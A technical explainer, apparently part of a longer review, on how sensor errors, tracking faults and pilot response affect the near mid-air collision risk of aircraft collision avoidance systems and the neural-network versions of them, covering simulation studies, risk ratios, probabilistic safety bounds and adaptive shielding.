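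Altitude errors can also reverse a vertical advisory, though this isn't always dangerous. *Modeling and simulation of intrinsic uncertainties in validation of collision avoidance systems* (Stroeve, Blom and colleagues, 2020) simulated two aircraft flying level at the same altitude on a collision course. With perfect sensors, TCAS always told the first aircraft to descend and the second to climb. With sensor errors, it told the first aircraft to climb in 50.6 per cent of 10,000 runs and to descend in 49.3 per cent.

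None of those runs ended in an NMAC, and neither did any of the 10,000 runs with ACAS Xa, where sensor errors reduced the average vertical separation from 1,200 to 1,061 ft. Either direction was safe, provided the aircraft moved apart. The HorizontalCAS analysis failed because it couldn't rule out that the system would keep changing direction. The simulations cover only one encounter, assume that pilots always respond, and leave out sensor failures.

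### Jumps, swaps and lost tracks

If the STM switches from ADS-B to a transponder track that still has a bearing error of 5 degrees at 10,000 ft, the intruder appears to move about 870 ft sideways in one second. The error limit therefore has to cover the least accurate source the STM might use, not just ADS-B.

Systems that combine ground and airborne sensors have similar problems. After flight tests, Sagetech recommended changes to operators' displays to prevent "mode jitter" between different pictures of the traffic. It also recommended continuous cross-checks between sensors for aircraft without transponders, and separation distances that account for delays and tracking errors.

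A tracker can also swap two aircraft, especially with radar, whose reports carry no identity code. If two intruders cross at right angles, each at 185 ft/s, a tracker that swaps them may combine one aircraft's position with the other's velocity. The velocity error is then about 262 ft/s, eight times the ADS-B limit, even if the radar measures every position perfectly.

If an intruder flying at 185 ft/s starts to turn at 3 degrees per second just as its reports stop, the STM's projected position is off by about 120 ft after 5 seconds and 480 ft after 10. The heading is off by 30 degrees after 10 seconds.

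The radar model that Ghatas and colleagues use never loses track of an aircraft within its field of view. That field extends 110 degrees to either side and 15 degrees above and below, leaving a 140-degree sector behind the ownship uncovered. An intruder 500 ft higher also leaves the field of view when it comes within about 1,900 ft horizontally. The FAA's draft radar order classifies an unreported loss of tracking as a Major failure and a reported loss as Minor.

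### Detecting the intruder early enough

HorizontalCAS can still avoid an NMAC if it first detects a head-on intruder 11,600 ft away, assuming perfect measurements and an immediate turn by the ownship. Ghatas and colleagues give their radar a tracking range of at least five nautical miles (about 30,400 ft) straight ahead. Between 60 and 90 degrees from the nose, the range falls to 46 per cent of that.

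Smaller sensors have less margin. In one of its flight tests, NASA (2020) found that a small sensor's range was too short for detecting and avoiding traffic. The researchers instead simulated a radar by removing ADS-B tracks outside a chosen field of view. In full missions, they set the range to 2.5 nautical miles (about 15,200 ft) and added no radar noise.

That is more than 11,600 ft, but it leaves little time for tracking and response. For a class B2 radar, the FAA's draft order normally allows 10 seconds between the last measurement and the manoeuvre. At the HorizontalCAS speeds, the aircraft get 3,850 ft closer in that time, which raises the required detection range to 15,450 ft. The 25 seconds allowed for class B1 raise it to about 21,200 ft.

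### When many aircraft lose accuracy together

Satellite-navigation faults and interference can affect many aircraft at once. An error that shifts both aircraft's measured positions equally cancels when the STM subtracts one position from the other. But jamming can leave every receiver in an area without a position. If a receiver detects a satellite fault that it cannot isolate, the FAA expects the ADS-B equipment to broadcast accuracy and integrity values of zero. The STM then has to track all the affected intruders by transponder or radar, with the much larger errors shown above. Spoofing, which imitates satellite signals or ADS-B messages, can shift a reported position by any distance, so the error can exceed any limit that a proof assumes.

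### The assumptions beside the equipment

The table compares the errors considered in the HorizontalCAS proof and the 5 per cent experiment with figures for real equipment. ADS-B accuracies are 95 per cent values, and the transponder and radar-coverage figures are the ones NASA used in simulation.

| Assumption | Value in the proof or experiment | Real equipment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position from ADS-B | exact in the proof; 5% of range in the experiment, which proved nothing | 304 ft; containment radius 1,215 ft | exceeds 5% within 1 nautical mile; containment radius exceeds it within 4 |
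| Position from radar | as above | angle: 0.5° bias plus 1.0° random error | mostly within 5%, but no proof exists at 5% |
| Position from a transponder | as above | bearing: 9° RMS, up to 27° | about 3 to 9 times the modelled angle |
| Intruder's heading | exact | about 10° with ADS-B at 185 ft/s; more if the tracker lags in a turn | neither the proof nor the experiment allows any error |
| Aircraft speeds | exactly 200 and 185 ft/s | ADS-B velocity within 33 ft/s | more than twice the 15 ft/s difference |
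| Age of the data | none | up to 0.6 s uncorrected | 111 ft at 185 ft/s |
| Countdown $\tau$ | exact | altitude in steps of 25 or 100 ft | can select the wrong network |
| Detection and tracking | every intruder, without interruption | radar covers 220° around the nose; tracks can drop or swap | no error limit applies |
| Largest possible error | never exceeds the stated limit | false ADS-B data up to once per 100,000 flight hours | no absolute limit |

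## What can be shown when sensor error has a probability rather than a limit?

Real sensors have no error limit, so aviation authorities judge a collision avoidance system by how much it lowers the probability of an NMAC. Simulations with random sensor errors can estimate this probability, but no published proof seems to bound it for an aircraft-avoidance network that receives noisy measurements. The closest result assumes exact measurements and gives an upper bound of about 6 per cent on the NMAC probability of VerticalCAS from the worst starting state.

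### The risk ratio

In a proof that no NMAC can occur, a single possible NMAC counts as a failure, however unlikely it is. Every real system would fail that test, because pilots ignore some advisories and sensors miss some aircraft. Safety studies instead simulate many encounters with and without the system and calculate

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{NMAC with the system})}{P(\text{NMAC without the system})}$$

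The result depends on which encounters the study simulates. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (Stroeve, 2023) describes encounter models that MIT Lincoln Laboratory built from US radar data. One used 5.8 million encounters recorded by 180 radars over 90 days. Such a model captures how often different combinations of speed, turn rate, climb rate and miss distance occur, and generates new encounters in similar proportions.

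EUROCONTROL's *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* (2022) compares a revised ACAS Xa with TCAS in simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. Stroeve reports that ACAS Xa was 16 to 24 per cent safer than TCAS when pilots followed their advisories, and 47 per cent safer when one of the two pilots did not.

A good risk ratio can hide collisions that the system itself causes, such as Bak and Tran's tail chase. Suppose analysts test two systems in the same million encounters, of which 1,000 end in an NMAC if neither aircraft reacts:

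| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| NMACs without the system | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| NMACs the system fails to prevent | 30 | 50 |
| New NMACs the system causes | 20 | 0 |
| NMACs with the system | 50 | 50 |
| Risk ratio | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both systems have the same ratio, but only System A causes new NMACs. Analysts can detect this difference by comparing the two runs of each encounter and counting the new NMACs separately.

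The ratio can also hide a rare situation in which the system always fails. If one encounter in 100,000 has the dangerous geometry, those encounters add only ten NMACs to the total for the million above.

### Noisy simulations of the compressed networks

Julian and colleagues tested their networks in simulated encounters with sensor noise. Their first experiment ran a single large network in 1.5 million encounters. Their second ran the 45 small networks that replaced it, and a score table they had revised since the first experiment, in 10 million encounters.

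| Networks tested | Encounters | NMAC probability with the table | NMAC probability with the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large network | 1.5 million | $1.546 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.272 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 45 small networks, first version | 10 million | $1.472 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.846 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 45 small networks, final version | 10 million | $1.472 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.451 \times 10^{-4}$ |

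When every encounter was weighted equally, the final networks had about 1,451 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) and the table had about 1,472. These figures are probably too close to show which is safer. The first version of the small networks was clearly worse than the table, with about 25 per cent more NMACs.

Julian and colleagues improved it with two changes to the training. The table included a penalty for ending an alert while the aircraft were still on course to pass within 4,000 ft of each other. This penalty had a sharp edge that the small networks reproduced badly, so the researchers removed it from the training data and added it back to the networks' output.

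The second change was to apply the TRM's penalties before deciding which advisory the training should treat as best. The TRM adds these penalties after looking up the scores. Training had widened the gap between the best advisory and the others, so the penalties often failed to change the networks' choice when they would have changed the table's.

Julian and colleagues describe a system that uses belief samples, so their simulations may include the averaging step that the closed-loop proofs leave out.

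They don't give the size of the sensor noise, its distribution or how long the errors last. They also report no runs without noise and none without a collision avoidance system, so readers can't use their figures to calculate a risk ratio or work out how many of the NMACs the noise caused.

### Simulating each encounter many times

Validation studies have mostly simulated each encounter once, with exact measurements, and accounted for altimeter error afterwards. Suppose two aircraft pass 300 ft apart vertically in the simulation, and their combined altitude error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 76 ft. The analyst calculates a 0.4 per cent chance that the error brings them within 100 ft, and adds 0.004 to the NMAC count.

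This method assumes that altimeter error changes the measured separation but not the advisories. The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), EUROCONTROL and the company everis built a simulator, CAVEAT, that does not make this assumption. CAVEAT runs the actual TCAS, ACAS Xa or ACAS Xu software on noisy measurements and repeats each encounter many times with new random errors.

Stroeve, in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, lists the errors that CAVEAT models. They affect altitude, heading, satellite position and speed, transponder range and bearing, and airborne radar. Each error can have a constant bias $b$, which the simulator draws once per run, and a varying part $j_t$. A typical form is

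$$\varepsilon_t = b + j_t, \qquad j_t = \alpha\, j_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;\sigma\, w_t$$

where $w_t$ is a new random number at each step and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the varying part. If $\alpha$ is 0, the varying part is independent from one step to the next. If $\alpha$ is close to 1, it changes slowly.

One of Stroeve's examples shows how much the older method can underestimate the probability of an NMAC. Two aircraft with ACAS Xa are descending, and only one pilot responds to advisories. With exact measurements, ACAS Xa first advises that pilot to maintain the descent and five seconds later to climb, and the aircraft pass 1,376 ft apart. With sensor errors, ACAS Xa sometimes advises the pilot to descend faster instead, and an NMAC follows. The older method, which would add an altitude error with a standard deviation of 76 ft to the 1,376 ft separation, would give this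 outcome a probability of practically zero.

In straight-line encounters where sensor errors caused at least one near mid-air collision (NMAC), the aircraft in most runs passed either less than 200 ft apart vertically or about 1,000 ft apart (about 1,300 ft with ACAS Xa). A bell curve around the error-free result can't describe these separations.

### How much did the estimates rise?

Stroeve compared the two ways of accounting for altimeter bias in four sets of 50,000 encounters. In each encounter, both aircraft had the same system and would have come within NMAC range if neither had reacted. The table shows how much higher the estimated NMAC probability was when the simulation included the bias from the start than when the bias was added afterwards.

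| Encounters | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight paths | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal turns | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes in vertical rate | 8.0% | 20% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

These percentages compare two estimates with the same altimeter error, so they don't measure how much sensor noise increases risk. The 63 per cent also refers to a small number, because ACAS Xa prevented most NMACs in encounters with horizontal turns.

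ACAS Xa's estimates rose by more than TCAS's in every set where the estimates changed. Stroeve suggests that ACAS Xa's designers may have tuned it using simulations that added altimeter error afterwards, which would leave it less robust to error during an encounter. The comparison doesn't test this explanation.

Every encounter in these sets was heading for an NMAC, so the simulations can't show whether a system causes NMACs between aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely.

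### Why pilots mattered more than sensors

Stroeve found that variation in pilot response usually added the most NMAC risk, and sensor error the least. A small sensor error often changes only the timing of an advisory, but if the pilot ignores the advisory, the aircraft doesn't make the manoeuvre at all.

Pilots ignore advisories quite often. Stroeve (2023) cites US data on 80,955 encounters in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. Outside parallel approaches, pilots responded 62 per cent of the time. Validation studies usually combine simulations in which both pilots respond with simulations in which one does not:

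$$P_R = R\,P_{\text{both}} + (1-R)\,P_{\text{one}}$$

Here $R$ is the response probability. If the NMAC probability is 0.1 per cent when both pilots respond and 2 per cent when only one does, then the overall NMAC probability at $R = 0.9$ is 0.29 per cent. About two-thirds of that risk comes from the 10 per cent of encounters in which only one pilot responds. The formula leaves out encounters in which neither pilot responds.

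Responding late to an advisory can be worse than not responding at all. In another of Stroeve's simulations, two aircraft with ACAS Xa passed 659 ft apart when both pilots responded normally and 450 ft apart when one ignored the advisory. When that pilot instead responded late, ACAS Xa reversed its advisory just as the pilot began to follow the first one, and an NMAC occurred.

*A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa* (Van Beek, 2021) also found that pilots matter greatly, but altimeter bias was among the three most influential settings, along with the probability of responding to the first advisory and the average delay. For ACAS Xa, making any one of the three twice as bad roughly doubled the NMAC probability.

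This ranking may not apply to the ACAS Xu networks. When an unmanned aircraft follows advisories automatically, most of the variation in pilot response disappears, so sensor error would account for a larger share of the remaining risk. In addition, TCAS and ACAS Xa advise climbs and descents, for which poor bearing measurements matter less than for the turns that the ACAS Xu networks advise.

### ACAS Xu in CAVEAT

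Stroeve also simulated the standardised ACAS Xu, but gives example flights rather than NMAC probabilities, all concerning its guidance for staying well clear of traffic. In one, two aircraft fly at 110 knots on courses that cross at 45 degrees. One remote pilot follows the guidance with a 12-second delay and steers back towards the planned route whenever the guidance allows it. That pilot's aircraft keeps turning away and back without getting past the other one, so it can't continue on its route. The two aircraft come within 1.4 km (about 4,600 ft) of each other, which is not an NMAC.

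With random sensor errors and delays, the same encounter ended this way only some of the time. In one run, the noise happened to break the cycle, and the aircraft turned the other way and passed behind the intruder at a distance of 1.8 km, after flying an extra 3.3 km. It still came closer than the well-clear rules allow.

### Bounding the probability of an NMAC

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) calculates an upper limit on the NMAC probability from every starting state, including dangerous ones that a simulation can miss. It uses a version of VerticalCAS whose networks also take the intruder's vertical rate as an input.

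The method starts like Julian and Kochenderfer's cell-by-cell analysis, by finding the set $A_c$ of advisories possible in each cell $c$. But it assigns each cell a probability instead of only marking it as reachable:

$$P(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \sum_i p_i \max_{c' \in C_i(c,a)} P(c')$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of one combination of the two aircraft's accelerations, and $C_i(c,a)$ contains every cell the aircraft could then reach. Cells that contain an NMAC have a probability of one. The result is cautious because the two maximums select the worst advisory possible in the cell and the worst cell each outcome could reach.

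For example, suppose the network could advise either a climb or a descent in a cell, and each advisory has two possible outcomes, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. For a climb, the worst cells reached under these outcomes have NMAC probabilities of 0.03 and 0.20, so the weighted average is $0.8 \times 0.03 + 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.064$. For a descent, the corresponding probabilities are 0.02 and 0.10, and the weighted average is 0.036. The method assigns the cell the larger value, 0.064.

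The size of the cells matters here too. In a simpler test, with an intruder that initially descends at 90 ft/s, Katz, Julian and colleagues split cells wherever the possible next states had very different probabilities:

| Number of cells | Upper limit on NMAC probability |
|---|---|
| 340,000 | 1.0 |
| 2.3 million | 0.372 |
| 8.9 million | 0.0305 |
| 12 million | 0.0268 |

The networks and the aircraft's motion were the same in every row. Only the over-approximation changed.

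The full calculation took about ten days and showed that the NMAC probability is at most 0.0605 from any starting state 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, or at most 0.0473 if both aircraft start in level flight. These limits can't be compared directly with the NMAC probability of about $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$ in the simulations by Julian and colleagues. The limits apply to the worst starting state of a pair already heading for a loss of horizontal separation, whereas the simulations average over many kinds of encounter.

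### Which randomness does the guarantee include?

The guarantee accounts for random accelerations but not sensor error, because the network always receives the true state. The intruder accelerates up or down at one-eighth of gravity or keeps its vertical rate, each with probability one third. The ownship follows the advisory from one second earlier, but when advised to manoeuvre, it accelerates in the wrong direction 20 per cent of the time.

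This is still less restrictive than Julian and Kochenderfer's assumptions. If the ownship can accelerate the wrong way at all, their method has to allow for it every second. Katz, Julian and colleagues give five wrong accelerations in a row a probability of $0.2^5$, or about 1 in 3,100. But that figure assumes each acceleration is independent of the ones before it, and a pilot who misunderstands an advisory may fly the wrong way for several seconds.

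Sensor error could enter the same calculation. An analyst could divide the possible errors into boxes, with probability $q_k$ for box $k$, and use ReluVal to find the advisories $A_{c,k}$ that the network could give for any error in that box. The formula would become

$$P(c) = \sum_k q_k \max_{a \in A_{c,k}} \sum_i p_i \max_{c' \in C_i(c,a)} P(c')$$

The last box could contain every very large error and allow all advisories, so the analysis wouldn't need a hard limit on sensor error. But this formula is valid only if the error is independent from one second to the next. If the error persists, the state has to include it.

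Separate work in *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis* (Katz, 2023) includes a random measurement error in the loop and uses the resulting risk estimates to train perception systems to avoid the most dangerous errors. It doesn't bound the NMAC probability of the VerticalCAS networks under sensor error.

### Adaptive shielding

Another approach adds a shield, which checks each of the controller's actions before the aircraft carries it out and replaces any that can't be proved safe. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) developed shields that become less restrictive as the aircraft learns about its surroundings. They prove the safety conditions beforehand in differential dynamic logic, using symbols for quantities that the aircraft will estimate in flight.

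The estimates come with a chosen probability of being wrong. Suppose an aircraft makes $n$ independent measurements of a fixed quantity, with Gaussian errors of standard deviation $\sigma$ and an average of $\bar{\omega}$. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, the true value is below

$$\bar{\omega} + \frac{\sigma\, z_\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $z_\varepsilon$ is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian error exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$. For a 1 in 10 million chance of being wrong, $z_\varepsilon$ is about 5.2. If each measurement of an intruder's constant climb rate has a standard deviation of 5 ft/s, one measurement gives an upper limit 26 ft/s above the measured value. Ten independent measurements reduce this margin to 8.2 ft/s. Over the next 20 seconds, the uncertainty in the intruder's altitude then falls from 520 to 164 ft.

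Each estimate is assigned a share of a chosen maximum error probability, so the total probability of a wrong limit stays below that maximum. The aircraft must select its measurements before it reads their values, because otherwise it could select the most favourable ones.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on an encounter based on ACAS X. The intruder either follows ACAS X rules and tries to avoid a collision, or behaves unpredictably, in which case the shield has to guard against the worst case. As the ownship gathers evidence about the intruder's behaviour, the shield narrows its bounds on the altitude the intruder will have when the aircraft meet. If the intruder appears to be following the rules, the shield then allows a gentler manoeuvre.

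The budget was 1 in 10 million per encounter. A learning agent controlled the ownship, and its score measured how well it did the task:

| | Average score after training | Crashes in training | Crashes in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 6.7 | 987 | 25 |
| Fixed shield | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptive shield | 6.6 | 0 | 0 |

In a test of 10,000 steps, the adaptive shield prevented every crash and barely reduced performance. That is far too few steps to check a probability of 1 in 10 million, so the guarantee depends on the proof and its assumptions.

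The proof assumes a known noise distribution and independent errors. If the ten climb-rate measurements in the example above all had the same error, averaging would not reduce it. The true climb rate would then exceed the calculated limit about 1 time in 20, instead of 1 time in 10 million.

The shield also checks each action using the exact current state. Noise affects only the observations the shield uses to estimate unknown quantities. The guarantee therefore does not cover an error in the intruder's measured position, unless the designer treats the true position as one of those unknowns.

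### A hard limit or a noise model?

Unlike a proof that assumes a hard error limit, a probabilistic guarantee can cover errors of any size, but it is only as accurate as its noise model.

Rare, large errors are the hardest to model. The equipment standards for TCAS and ACAS Xa describe altimeter error with a Gaussian distribution, while ICAO uses a double exponential, which gives large errors more weight. With a standard deviation of 76 ft for both, the probability that the altitude reads at least 200 ft too high is 0.4 per cent under the Gaussian and 1.2 per cent under the double exponential. At 400 ft, the probability is about 4,000 times as high under the double exponential as under the Gaussian. Measurements near the centre of the distribution are little help in deciding which model is right at 400 ft.

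Stroeve and colleagues note that the standards also differ on whether the error changes during an encounter. ICAO's model keeps it constant, while the equipment standards include a part that varies.

Whether errors are independent over time matters just as much. Suppose a measurement error has a 5 per cent chance of being large enough to cause a wrong turn, and an NMAC follows only if the error stays that large for ten seconds. If the errors are independent from one second to the next, the probability of an NMAC is $0.05^{10}$, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If the same error lasts throughout the encounter, the probability is 1 in 20. Satellite position errors are much closer to the second case, since they change little over 30 seconds.

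The two approaches can also be combined. Suppose a proof rules out an NMAC as long as every error stays within a limit, and each measurement's error has a probability of at most $q$ of exceeding that limit. Over $n$ measurements, the probability of an NMAC is then at most $nq$, whether or not the errors are independent. If $q$ is 1 in 10 million and there is one measurement a second for a minute, the probability is at most 6 in a million.

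But the proof has to succeed with an error limit large enough to make $q$ that small. For an ADS-B position that just meets the US rules, this limit is the 1,215 ft containment radius, and equipment malfunctions need a separate allowance. If the limit is instead the 304 ft accuracy figure, $q$ is 5 per cent, so $nq$ is 3 over the same minute, which is too large to be a useful bound on a probability.
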